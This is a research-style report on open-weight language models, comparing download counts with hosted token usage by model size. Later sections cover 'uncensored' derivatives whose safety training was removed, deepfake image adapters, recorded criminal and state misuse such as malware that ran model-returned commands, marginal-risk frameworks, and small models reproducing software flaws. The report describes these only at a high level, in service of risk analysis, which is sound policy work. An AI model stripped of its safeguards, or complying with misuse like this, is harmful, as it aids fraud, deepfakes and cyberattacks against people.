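Bonsai-27B is smaller on disk than an ordinary 8B model. Its developer, Prism ML, stores nearly every parameter as one of two values, plus a little extra data, for an average of 1.125 bits per parameter. Hugging Face reports that Bonsai-27B keeps about 90 per cent of the 16-bit model's benchmark scores and produces about 44 tokens a second on a laptop. It had 633,000 downloads within two weeks of its release in July 2026.

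Treating every 27B model as too large for an ordinary laptop would therefore already be wrong. It is less clear whether Bonsai is more useful than an 8B or 9B model that needs the same memory, because the lost 10 per cent could cancel out much of the advantage of its size. Owners of a Mac with 32 GB of memory face a similar choice, since it can run either Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-bolt, which has 74B parameters, or an ordinary 27B model.

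Mixture-of-experts models weaken the link in another way. Laguna S 2.1, from the American company Poolside, has 118B parameters but uses only 8B for each token, which makes it practical on a workstation with 128 GB of memory. Such a workstation costs far more than a typical laptop, but an enthusiast or a small business can buy one.

Ollama can also run a model that doesn't fit on the GPU by putting part of it in the computer's main memory, but the model then runs more slowly. Agent Community's *The Open-Weight Local Revolution* (2026), a newsletter, credits a new llama.cpp option, `--tensor-read-lazy`, with helping to make models above 125B "viable on consumer GPUs". "Viable" may mean only that the models run. The weights of a 125B model at 4 bits take up about 63 GB, while a high-end gaming card has 24 to 32 GB, so most of the weights have to be kept somewhere slower.

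Long documents and coding tasks require even more memory. Morph estimates that a 70B model needs about 14 GB of extra memory to handle 32,000 tokens of text. Ollama's default limit is 4,096 tokens, even for models that can handle 256,000. A large model that fits in memory for short questions may therefore not fit when an AI agent has to read a whole codebase.

Enthusiasts' requests suggest which sizes they find practical. CloudRift describes a thread of 552 comments about Qwen3.8 in which developers asked Alibaba to keep releasing models of 4B to 27B, especially 9B and 14B. Some also wanted a model of 60B to 80B for machines with 128 GB of memory. Although these developers have better hardware than most people, they mostly asked for models far smaller than a flagship.

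Longpre and colleagues found a similar gap across the hub. Newly created models were larger on average than downloaded models, and their average size was growing faster. They suggest that use may lag behind development by more than a year. If so, some of today's large GGUF files could become popular once people have better computers, but for now a file's existence is poor evidence that many people run it.

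Ollama is a tool for running models locally, but its catalogue also includes models that run only on Ollama's servers. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, Mistral Large 4 and several other very large models are available only with a "cloud" tag. The command to run them is almost the same as for a 4B model, but the weights never reach the user's computer. gpt-oss, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 have both local and cloud versions, so their pull counts may include people who never downloaded the weights.

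## Hosted services and the use of large open models

The best evidence that small models may not account for most use comes from hosted services, which run models on their own computers and charge customers by the token. According to Lambert and Brand, two DeepSeek models of 671B parameters each processed up to 75.6 per cent of open-model tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, in June 2025. By contrast, all models of 250B parameters and above account for roughly 5 per cent of language model downloads, or less.

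### One copy, many customers

Hosting a flagship takes expensive hardware, but the same GPUs can process many customers' requests at once, so each customer pays little. In 2025, OpenRouter's customers paid an average of 39 cents per million tokens for DeepSeek-V3-0324, an updated version of V3. Someone who used a million tokens a month would have paid less than five dollars a year for a model that needs over 1,300 GB of memory at 16 bits.

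OpenRouter resells access to models from nearly every major developer, closed and open. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) explains that a buyer can switch models by changing one piece of text in their software, and pays the developer's price plus a small fee. Several hosts often compete to serve the same open model, and OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) counts 131 hosts in all. If each host downloaded a new flagship model once, the 131 downloads would be negligible beside the millions for a popular small model, yet every OpenRouter customer could use the flagship.

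The marketplace grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026.

### How token share is measured

For each request, OpenRouter records the model, the host and the number of tokens. The token count covers the text the customer sends and the text the model writes, including any hidden reasoning. A model's token share is its tokens divided by all the tokens in the comparison, so it depends heavily on what the comparison includes.

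The 75.6 per cent is a share of open-model tokens only, and closed models still processed most of the text on OpenRouter in 2025. The figure is probably somewhat too high, because Lambert and Brand had data only for the ten leading open models each month. If those ten processed 80 per cent of all open-model tokens, for instance, the two DeepSeek models' share would be 0.756 × 80, or about 60 per cent.

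The top-ten limit can also make a developer's models seem unused. Meta's share fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August, but this means only that no Llama model was in the top ten. The limit probably undercounts small models the most, because their use is spread over many rival models, none of which stays popular for long.

Very large models still led in January 2026. DeepSeek had 31.1 per cent of the tokens, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309B model released the month before, had 27.2 per cent.

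### Small, medium and large models

The most direct evidence on size comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) of more than 100 trillion tokens. It classes open models under 15B parameters as small, those from 15B to under 70B as medium, and those of 70B or more as large. Its small class therefore includes 14B models, which are above the 10B limit used here.

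Over the year to November 2025, small models' share of open-model tokens fell while the shares of medium and large models rose, even though developers kept releasing small models. Medium models had hardly any use until Qwen2.5-Coder-32B came out in November 2024. Mistral Small 3 and gpt-oss-20b followed. Among large models, Qwen3-235B, GLM-4.5-Air and gpt-oss-120b attracted sustained use.

Price doesn't explain the shift, because small models are usually cheaper. DeepSeek-V3-0324 cost nearly eight times as much per token as Qwen2-7B-Instruct but had about 4,400 times the usage. Aubakirova and colleagues picked the Qwen model as an example of a cheap model that few people use, so the usage gap for a typical small model would be narrower.

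A more likely reason is that hosted customers don't have to fit the model into their own memory. Mozilla used an index of benchmark scores to compare the best models that run on different hardware. The best model for a single GPU scored 23 points below the top model, and the best for a single server scored 10 points below. Hosted customers can use a higher-scoring model than a single GPU can run for a fraction of a cent per request.

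Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that the era of small models dominating the open ecosystem "might be behind", but they acknowledge that people often run small models on their own machines, where OpenRouter can't record their use. Total use of small models may therefore have grown even as their share on OpenRouter fell.

### The rankings in late 2026

Open-weight models handled 78 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 23 November 2026, up from 31 per cent a year earlier. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reported that their share also grew on Vercel's AI Gateway, a similar service for software developers, reaching 56 per cent of tokens in August, their first majority.

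These totals don't separate open models by size, but the most used models give some indication. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for the week to 7 December put DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 first, with 77.8 trillion tokens, and an earlier version of the same model second, with 13 trillion. The ranking doesn't give their sizes. The free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550B parameters, was ninth, with 4.56 trillion tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM 5.3 were also in the top ten, and their predecessors, Kimi K3 and GLM-5, have 2,800B and at least 250B parameters respectively. At least three of the ten are therefore almost certainly large open models.

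The most used models aren't necessarily flagships. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash processed 12.6 trillion tokens that week, more than three times as many as GLM 5.3. "Flash" usually means a faster and cheaper version, which is useful to people running AI agents that make hundreds of requests for one task. But a Flash model can still be far too big for a home computer. MiMo-V2-Flash, for example, has 309B parameters. The evidence that people use large hosted models heavily is therefore stronger than the evidence that they heavily use the largest model in each family.

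A single model can also determine how much a whole size class is used. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 had about a quarter of all OpenRouter tokens in the week to 1 November, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化*, a Chinese analysis of the weekly rankings. Three weeks later it had 65 trillion of 210 trillion tokens, or 31 per cent, by the figures in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. Part of this growth came from customers of the previous version, whose software could switch to the new one without code changes.

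Special offers affect the rankings too. MiniMax M3.1 Flash processed 13.7 trillion tokens in its last free week and 6.23 trillion in its first paid week, a drop of 55 per cent. Nemotron may be in the top ten largely because it is free.

### Tokens, people and computation

Most tokens on OpenRouter now come from software agents. In November 2026, accounts that behaved like agents sent 79 per cent of the tokens but made 21 per cent of the requests. The average agent request in October had 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. An agent sends its instructions, files and earlier results back to the model at each step, so 99 per cent of its tokens are input.

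A few busy agents can therefore give a model a large token share. *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026), citing Mozilla's July edition, reports that the five models with the most tokens in June 2026 were all open-weight, but that Google's closed models led on requests with 28.7 per cent. This objection has since weakened, because Mozilla's September edition shows DeepSeek overtaking Google on weekly requests on 3 August, after Google had led for 51 weeks. Requests don't measure how many people use a model either, but DeepSeek's lead no longer depends entirely on the length of what agents send.

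Downloads are an even poorer guide to how much work a model does. Friedman points out that a downloaded model may never run at all, or may answer billions of requests. The amount of computation also depends on the model's design. A common approximation is:

computation ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per active parameter.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct show how the three measures can differ. The Llama model uses all 8B parameters for every token, while the Qwen model uses 3B of its 80B. The download figures are real, but the token figures are invented: hosts process one trillion tokens with the Llama model and two trillion with the Qwen model over the same period.

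| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-Next-80B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads, to May 2026 | 152.4M | 15.3M | Llama, 10 to 1 |
| Tokens (assumed) | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | Qwen, 2 to 1 |
| Operations | 1.6 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²² | Llama, 4 to 3 |

The small model has more downloads and uses more computation, but the large one processes more tokens. If the large model were DeepSeek-R1, which has 37B active parameters, instead of the Qwen model, and it processed the same two trillion tokens, it would need about nine times as much computation as the small one. Either size can therefore rank higher by computation, depending on how many parameters are active.

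The example assumes the host processes every token from scratch. In practice, hosts keep the results for text an agent has sent and reuse them when it sends the same text again. OpenRouter reports that new input costs customers nearly eight times as much as this reused input, and output 28 times as much. If nine-tenths of the Qwen model's tokens were reused input, its computation would fall by nearly 90 per cent, but its token share would stay the same. Much of the recent growth in tokens comes from agents that reread their own work, so computation has probably grown more slowly than the number of tokens.

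### Where downloads and tokens agree

Lambert and Brand say that all the available usage data correlate strongly with Hugging Face downloads. This holds well when models are compared by country. Chinese open models passed American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, and the Chinese share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter rose from 2.8 per cent to 72.7 per cent in the 14 months to January 2026.

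It's a poor description of developers. The table combines downloads from Lambert and Brand with token totals from Aubakirova and colleagues:

| Developer | Total downloads | OpenRouter tokens, Nov 2024 to Nov 2025 | Tokens per download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 942M (March 2026) | 5.59 trillion | 5,900 |
| Meta | 476M (March 2026) | 3.96 trillion | 8,300 |
| DeepSeek | 128M (January 2026) | 14.37 trillion | 112,000 |
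| Mistral | 124M (January 2026) | 2.92 trillion | 23,500 |

DeepSeek has 19 times as many tokens per download as Qwen. The dates differ by a few months, but that can't account for such a wide gap. Lambert and Brand attribute it to heavy use of a few DeepSeek flagship models. Qwen's downloads come mostly from its small models.

Models under 10B have about 75 per cent of downloads, but the open models with the most tokens in 2025 and early 2026 were far larger. Even within the class of 250B and above, downloads are an unreliable guide to hosted use. DeepSeek leads on both measures, but MiMo-V2-Flash wasn't among the class's ten most downloaded models in May 2026, four months after it had over a quarter of the tokens. Llama 3.1 405B was second in the class by downloads, although by August 2025 Meta had no model in OpenRouter's monthly top ten.

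### What the hosted figures leave out

Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data because they judged its users and selection of models too limited, and its figures skewed towards models that people can't get through another API (a connection that lets software send requests to a model). They consider their filtered download counts by far the most reliable measure of adoption.

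OpenRouter's sample is unusual. Roleplay, such as interactive stories and conversations with invented characters, accounted for more than half of its open-model tokens in 2025, which is unlikely to be true of businesses in general. Yicai Global notes that the figures also leave out developers' own APIs, large cloud platforms, consumer apps and companies' private servers. Not all of these omissions inflate the share of large models. DeepSeek, for example, sells access to its models directly, so OpenRouter probably misses much of their use. Filtered downloads are better for estimating how many people have a copy of a model, but they don't measure how much text a hosted copy processes.

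For a comparison of sizes, the more serious omission is local use. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post from Mozilla.ai, argues that small models are probably common in private tools for translation, summarising and data processing. The post gives no figures for this use and promotes the company's own product for recording it.

A rough calculation shows how heavily people would have to use small models locally to match the use of open-weight models on OpenRouter. Open-weight models processed about 195 trillion tokens there in the last full week of November 2026 (78 per cent of 250 trillion). Ollama's text-generating families with only models under 10B had about 148 million pulls by May. To match OpenRouter's total, each pull would have to represent someone who processes 1.3 million tokens a week, or about 54 requests a day at 3,500 tokens a request. Many of the people who pulled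 these models have surely stopped using them.

People chatting with small models at home are therefore unlikely to process as many tokens as OpenRouter's customers. The calculation leaves out other local tools and Ollama's mixed families, such as Llama 3.1, but also all hosted use outside OpenRouter. Company use is harder to estimate. A business that runs an 8B model on its own servers to sort millions of documents could process more text than thousands of home users, and neither OpenRouter nor Ollama's pull counter would record it.

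## Derivatives built or used for harm

People who remove the safeguards from open language models mostly work on models small enough to run on a home computer, with a clear peak at about 8B parameters. Ordinary use is also heaviest around that size, so harmful modification seems to follow the same pattern. There is much less evidence on actual misuse, and little of it includes the model's size.

Researchers call a model "uncensored" if it answers requests that developers usually train models to refuse. Hosted services rarely offer one. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter in October 2025. Most people who want one have to download it, usually from Hugging Face, so that is the best place to count uncensored models.

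### Three counts of uncensored models

Sokhansanj searched the hub for words such as "uncensored" in models' names, tags and descriptions. 10a Labs, an AI security company, used a longer list of keywords for *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), including Chinese and Japanese ones, and added everything from 15 prolific uploaders. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues started from 1,218 known uncensored models and looked for others with the same ancestors or training data. Their method can find uncensored models that uploaders don't label as such.

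| Study | Data up to | Models found | Evidence on size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | March 2025 | 11,598 | Nine of the ten most downloaded have 7B or fewer |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Peak at 8.1B |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,182 | 41% have 3–8B |

The counts overlap, so adding them together would count many models more than once. They are also a small share of the whole hub. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, reports that the hub held 2.67 million models at the end of February 2026, and the models 10a Labs found are less than 0.5% of that. The models Sokhansanj counted had 43.1 million downloads in total, not much more than the 38.4 million for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone.

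Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies a total of about 179 million. Ten models account for nearly half of that total. Several of these, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1 and GPT-Neo, never had safeguards to remove. Sokhansanj's total is therefore a better estimate for deliberately altered models, although the search terms included "roleplay", which probably caught some ordinary fiction-writing models too. 10a Labs used an AI model to discard about 30 per cent of the results as false matches, but didn't measure how often the model was wrong.

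All of the counts are growing quickly. 10a Labs found about 89 new uncensored originals a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, once a tool that automates the work was available. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. The whole hub roughly quadrupled between June 2024 and February 2026, which explains only part of the increase.

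### Why so many are 8B models

About 1,750 of Sokhansanj's models, a fifth of the total, have close to 8.1B parameters. There are smaller peaks at about 3B and 13B. The most common repository size is 15.8 GB, about the size of an 8B model stored at 16 bits, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. 10a Labs also attributes the popularity of 3–8B models to consumer hardware. It doesn't say how many of the other 59 per cent are smaller and how many are larger.

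The choice of base model also affects size. Sokhansanj attributes 4,386 of the models, about half, to Llama and at least 1,525 to Qwen. Some of those counted as Llama may be built on other developers' models, because the method relied partly on tags and many companies have copied Llama's design. Llama 3.1 has no model between 8B and 70B, so people who want to run one at home nearly always use the 8B.

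Qwen comes in many more sizes, and its share is rising. It was the base for 16.6 per cent of the uncensored models created before March 2025 and 32.1 per cent of those created in the following six months. In the 10a Labs data, which run to March 2026, Llama and Qwen have about 30 per cent each. Qwen's growth may flatten the peak at 8B, but none of the three studies tracks size over time. Enterprise DNA's *An "uncensored" 27B open-weight model claiming near-frontier reasoning at 4-bit quantization* reports 552,026 downloads for an altered version of Qwen3.6-27B, a possible sign of a move to larger models. This is only one model, though it fits the wider move towards 30B models on home computers.

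No reliable figure exists for downloads of uncensored models by size. Sokhansanj writes that 8B models at full or near-full precision account for 89.9 per cent of downloads, but this seems to be a mistake. Quantized models had 10.1 per cent of downloads, and the remaining 89.9 per cent includes unquantized models of every size.

*Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, notes that researchers have removed the safeguards even from Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Few people could run a model that large.

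Sokhansanj also tested whether size affects how readily an uncensored model complies, by giving 50 unsafe requests to 20 uncensored models and five originals. The uncensored models complied with 80 per cent of the requests on average and the originals with 19 per cent, and larger models were no more compliant than smaller ones. But the smallest model tested had 14B parameters, so the result doesn't cover the most common size. A model that complies may also lack the skill to do what was asked. For example, an 8B model may agree to write malware but produce code that doesn't work.

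### Is the pattern different from that of ordinary derivatives?

Uncensored models probably don't differ much in size from other derivatives, although nobody has published a size distribution for all derivatives to compare them with. A typical uncensored model is about twenty times as large as the median download on the hub, but mainly because Sokhansanj left out embedding models and other small tools. Uncensored models cluster at about the same size as the most downloaded language models.

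Repackaged copies could distort the comparison in the other direction. They make up two-thirds of the repositories that 10a Labs found, an average of 2.4 for each original, whereas Lambert and Brand exclude them from their count of ordinary derivatives. Most of these copies are made for home computers, so including them probably makes uncensored models look smaller. A few people also strongly influence the results. One uploader's 192 models have about 1,800 copies by others, roughly 14 per cent of the dataset, so the sizes that person chose would visibly affect any chart.

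Uncensored models divide about evenly between Qwen and Llama, which is close to the split among fine-tunes. In *hf derivatives monthly*, Qwen has 1.4 times as many fine-tunes as Meta and seven times as many adapters. Fine-tunes are the fairer comparison because uncensored models are mostly complete models, not adapters. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face, gives Qwen 4.7 times as many derivatives as Llama, but most of that lead comes from adapters.

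The peak at 8B is probably real. It appears in Sokhansanj's data, fits the range that 10a Labs reports, and is consistent with the most downloaded models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, whose search method doesn't depend on keywords. The data don't show that uncensored models are smaller or larger than other modified language models.

### Adapters that depict real people

Deepfakes are realistic synthetic pictures of identifiable people, and many of the models that make them are small adapters. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a hub for image models, at the end of 2024. These models had 14.9 million downloads, and 80 per cent were tagged as LoRA adapters. Some of the people depicted were not celebrities, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

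Hawkins and colleagues hand-labelled 15,349 of the more popular variants of two families to see which base models people used. They don't give parameter counts, so the sizes below are the developers' figures for the best-known versions.

| Base family | Parameters | Variants checked | Deepfake variants | Deepfake downloads on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | About 1B (version 1.5) and 3.5B (XL) | 10,991 | 810 (7%) | 759,000 |
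| Flux | 12B | 4,358 | 1,271 (29%) | 722,000 |

About 96 per cent of the deepfake variants depicted women. Flux came out in August 2024, and within five months its deepfake variants had nearly as many downloads as Stable Diffusion's. By December, 44 per cent of new Flux adapters on Civitai depicted identifiable people. People who make deepfakes are evidently willing to use a larger base model, since they moved quickly to Flux, which made better pictures and still ran on a consumer graphics card.

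Flux is also a popular base for ordinary adapters, but figures from Hugging Face don't include most of the harmful ones. Only 197 of the deepfake variants in the table were on Hugging Face, and the rest were on Civitai.

Even Flux is tiny beside a flagship language model such as DeepSeek-R1, which has 56 times as many parameters. One reason is that an image generator has a narrower job. It has to connect a short description with shapes, textures and lighting, but it doesn't have to store millions of facts, write software or work through a long proof. Another reason is that extra parameters slow down every step of generation. A diffusion model, the usual type of image generator, starts with random noise and removes a little at a time, running the network over the whole picture at each step.

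The gap also depends partly on how parameters are counted. By active parameters, DeepSeek-R1 is only about three times as large as Flux, which uses all 12B at every step. It still needs far more memory, so someone with a gaming PC can modify Flux but not DeepSeek-R1. Sokhansanj left diffusion models out of the study of uncensored models partly for this reason, noting that people run and modify them locally much more often than they do language models.

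These deepfake figures don't measure how many images people made. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) comes closer, because its investigators monitored requests to image-editing apps on Hugging Face. They found that 73 per cent of requests were sexual, and that 83 per cent of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. The published summary doesn't break the requests down by model size. The investigators could count these requests only because the apps ran on a hosted platform, and nobody has a similar count for models run on home computers.

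### Recorded misuse

Only a few public reports of misuse name both an open language model and its size. The largest model in these cases is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. In July 2025, Ukraine's Computer Emergency Response Team found malware that sent requests to this model through Hugging Face's hosted service and ran the commands the model returned (The Hacker News, 2025). The malware collected documents from infected computers. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of cyberattacks, describes it as the first known malware to query language models during an attack and attributes it to APT28, a Russian state hacking group.

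Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, concluded that a Russian influence network called CopyCop was probably running two uncensored versions of Llama 3 8B on its own servers to write its articles. Cato Networks (2025), a security company, examined Nytheon AI, a criminal chatbot service whose operators had assembled several open models in GGUF format. The largest was an 18.4B mixture-of-experts model derived from Llama 3.2. The text-only Llama 3.2 models have 1B and 3B parameters, so somebody had presumably combined several copies of the 3B. A rule based on the size of the original release would have classified this model by the size of its much smaller parent.

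Earlier cases look similar. *Malla* (2024), a study of criminal services that use language models, found two projects running on Pygmalion-13B. Other reports omit the model's size. The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025* describes a criminal tool that used Mixtral but does not specify whether it was the version with about 47B parameters or the one with about 141B.

The models in these cases range from 8B to 32B parameters where the size is known. None is a flagship with hundreds of billions of parameters, but there are too few cases to show which sizes criminals use most. The cases that become public are also a biased sample, because an AI company can search its own logs for scams and close the accounts responsible, but can't see what people do with a model on their own computers. Michigan Public notes that developers of open models have no way to monitor such use. In The Record's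 comparison, xAI could cut off a criminal tool that relied on Grok, its hosted model, but nobody can do the same to a copy of Mixtral on a criminal's own server.

An invented example shows how strong this selection effect could be. Suppose criminals misuse hosted models 200 times and local models 800 times, and investigators discover half of the hosted cases but 1 per cent of the local ones. The public record would contain 100 hosted cases and eight local ones, so local misuse would make up 80 per cent of all cases but only 7 per cent of recorded ones. Because local models are usually smaller, the record would greatly understate the role of small models in misuse.

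10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend an uncensored model, and classed 411 of them as explicitly malicious. One family of uncensored models powers 30 per cent of the applications, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to its place in Ollama's library, where developers can install it with a single command. The number of new applications also began to rise before the number of uncensored models surged. Convenience may therefore matter more than the number of models available. 10a Labs sorts the applications by model family, not by size.

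The public record is even less informative about the most serious cases. *Guardrails Under Test* describes Tech Against Terrorism's tracker of more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help. These cases involved at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. The article doesn't say how many of the tools used open models or how large those models were, and no public dataset appears to sort recorded misuse of any kind by model size.

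## What the figures imply about the risk of open release

The most widely used model sizes don't necessarily do the most harm. Small models probably account for more of the frequent harms of open release, such as fraud, because many more people have them. Flagship models matter more for rare catastrophes, which depend on what a model can do. Models that run on a home computer tend to match earlier flagships within about a year, so this division keeps shifting.

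### From users to expected harm

A rough estimate of the harm from releasing a model multiplies three quantities:

expected added harm = users × fraction who misuse the model × added harm per misuse

The formula assumes one misuse per misuser. "Added" harm is harm beyond what the same person could have done without the model.

Llama 3.1 gives a worked example, with downloads as a rough stand-in for users. By May 2026, the 8B-Instruct had 152.4 million downloads and the two versions of the 405B had 24.5 million combined, a ratio of 6.2 to 1. If one user in 10,000 misuses either model, 15,240 people misuse the 8B and 2,450 misuse the 405B. The two sizes then carry equal risk if each misuse of the 405B adds 6.2 times as much harm as each misuse of the 8B. If it adds more than that, the 405B is the riskier release despite having fewer users.

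A sixfold difference in damage is easy to imagine for some kinds of misuse but not others. A well-written scam email probably doesn't do six times more damage than a badly written one, but a working attack on software that thousands of companies use could do far more than six times the damage of a failed attempt.

The break-even figure also depends heavily on how downloads translate into users:

| Assumption | Users of the 8B per user of the 405B |
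|---|---|
| One user per download, both versions of the 405B | 6.2 |
| One user per download, 405B-Instruct only | 39 |
| Only a third of the 8B's downloads are separate users | 2.1 |
| Hosts serve ten people from each 405B download | 0.6 |

The numbers in the last two assumptions are invented, but repeated downloads and hosting are common. In the last row, the flagship has more users than the small model, so the flagship would carry more risk even if a misuse of either model did the same harm.

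The fraction of users who misuse a model may also differ by size. People who remove safeguards from language models mostly choose models of about 8B, which suggests that the fraction is higher for small models. A host can also cut off a customer who misuses a flagship model, but has no control over a small model running on someone's laptop. However, a criminal who pays to run a 405B model privately probably has a more serious plan than someone experimenting at home. Nobody has measured the fraction for small or large models, so the formula is more useful for identifying the assumptions behind an argument than for producing a number.

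### Harm compared with what was already available

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this added harm "marginal risk". *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method for assessing it. An assessor specifies the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and examines the existing defences. The assessor then presents evidence of the risk that open models add, considers how hard that added risk is to defend against, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that research on threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons was too limited to establish how much risk open models added.

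Developers now justify releases by comparing a new model's risks with those of existing models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenAI gave this comparison more weight for its open-weight models than for earlier releases because a developer can do little once the weights are public. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that a new open coding model scored no higher than similar open models on chemical and biological tests, and concluded that the release was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe.

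The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, a 501B model from the American AI company Reflection, with 12 other open models. Beam scored highest on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, at 61 per cent, but four other models were within a point of it. Reflection judged from this and other tests that Beam's added biological risk was immaterial.

The weakness of this approach is that the baseline rises with every release. If ten models in a row each improve a dangerous ability by 5 per cent, no single release looks important, but the tenth model is 63 per cent better than the one before the series began. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a flagship model, scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks on a widely used piece of browser software, while the previous best open model scored 24 per cent. Kimi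 K3 therefore raised the baseline, and the next open model to score 32 per cent will count as adding no risk under this approach.

The risk added by an open model also depends on which closed models people can already use. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government institutes, found that K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the best closed models. K3 therefore adds little to the hacking ability of someone who already has unrestricted use of those models, but more to that of someone whose account a closed developer would suspend.

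A small model's added risk is best judged against what the same person could already run on the same hardware. An 8B model that matches a two-year-old flagship adds little for a group that can rent GPUs, but it may add a lot for someone who has only a laptop and doesn't want a host to see their requests. Most new 8B models, though, are released when dozens of similar ones are already available, so a model can have 100 million downloads and very little added risk. This seems to be the best argument against treating the most downloaded model as the most dangerous.

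### Frequent harms and rare, severe ones

Fraud and sexual deepfakes are frequent harms. Each incident usually affects one person or a few, and the total rises roughly in line with the number of people who have a suitable model and want to misuse it. How widely a model is distributed therefore matters a great deal, and the model needs only a modest ability to write a plausible message or alter a photograph.

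A biological attack or a major act of sabotage needs only one capable actor. If a fraction p of users are capable of such an attack and willing to try it, the chance that a model with n users has at least one of them is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If an average of one user in a million is a would-be attacker, the chance that there is at least one is 9.5 per cent among 100,000 users, 63 per cent among a million and nearly 100 per cent among 10 million. But the ten would-be attackers expected among 10 million users would gain nothing from a model that can't help with the attack.

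A small model that is very unlikely to help an attacker succeed can still pose as much risk as a flagship if it has enough users. Suppose one user in a million is a capable attacker, and a flagship with 100,000 users gives such an attacker a 1 per cent chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. A small model with 10 million users would have ten such attackers, so it would produce the same expected number if it gave each a chance of only 0.01 per cent.

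This calculation treats attackers as a random sample of users, which they probably aren't. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of actor. Lone actors mainly gain information and troubleshooting help from AI, but still lack expertise and practical skill. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so the same information helps them more. States already have strong capabilities and may gain less in relative terms. An organised group can also rent GPUs and choose the most capable model available, whether 100,000 people use it or 10 million, so a flagship's low download count does little to reduce the risk from such groups.

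Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models how much a release adds for each group:

added capability after t years = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group, and λ is the rate at which the group would otherwise obtain an adequate substitute. Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, an average wait of just over a year, and at 0.70 for defenders. One year after a release, the release accounts for 39 per cent of q for the adversaries and 50 per cent for the defenders, because they would probably have got the rest from a substitute anyway. Opportunists with no other way to get a substitute have a λ near zero, so they gain almost all of q.

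These rates are assumptions, not measurements, and each of the four release policies Commey compares is best for some set of inputs. The distinction between actors still helps in thinking about model size. Small models do the most to make access easier, so their added risk is likely to come mainly from opportunists. The added risk of a flagship comes from anyone who can use abilities that no earlier open model had.

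### What small open models can already do

There is better evidence about small models' hacking ability than about their help with biological weapons. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, tested Qwen models of 4B to 35B on ten real software flaws. Each model received a program's source code and a description of the flaw. It then had to produce an input that crashed the faulty version but not the repaired one. The models had three attempts at each task, and these are some of the results:

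| Model | Successful attempts out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18 |
| Qwen3.5-27B at 4 bits | 19 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 21 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 21 |

Every model, including the 4B, solved most of the six easier tasks, but the harder ones required the 27B. Storing the 27B at 4 bits cut its weights from 54 GB to 14 GB without changing which tasks it solved. With only ten tasks, a difference of one or two attempts means little. The models were also told what flaw to look for. Crashing a program is only an early step towards breaking into a computer, but a small model can clearly do part of the work.

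Finding unknown flaws is much harder. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), the best closed model found 116 different bugs in the core of Windows, while three open-weight models found 13 to 19 each. *HoF-Bench* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which open models with 3B to 5B active parameters reproduced much of the published analysis of flaws that frontier models had found. Someone had first isolated the relevant code for them. Two of those models were gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, so the result applies more to models that are cheap to run than to small ones. Such models seem most useful to an attacker who has already narrowed the search.

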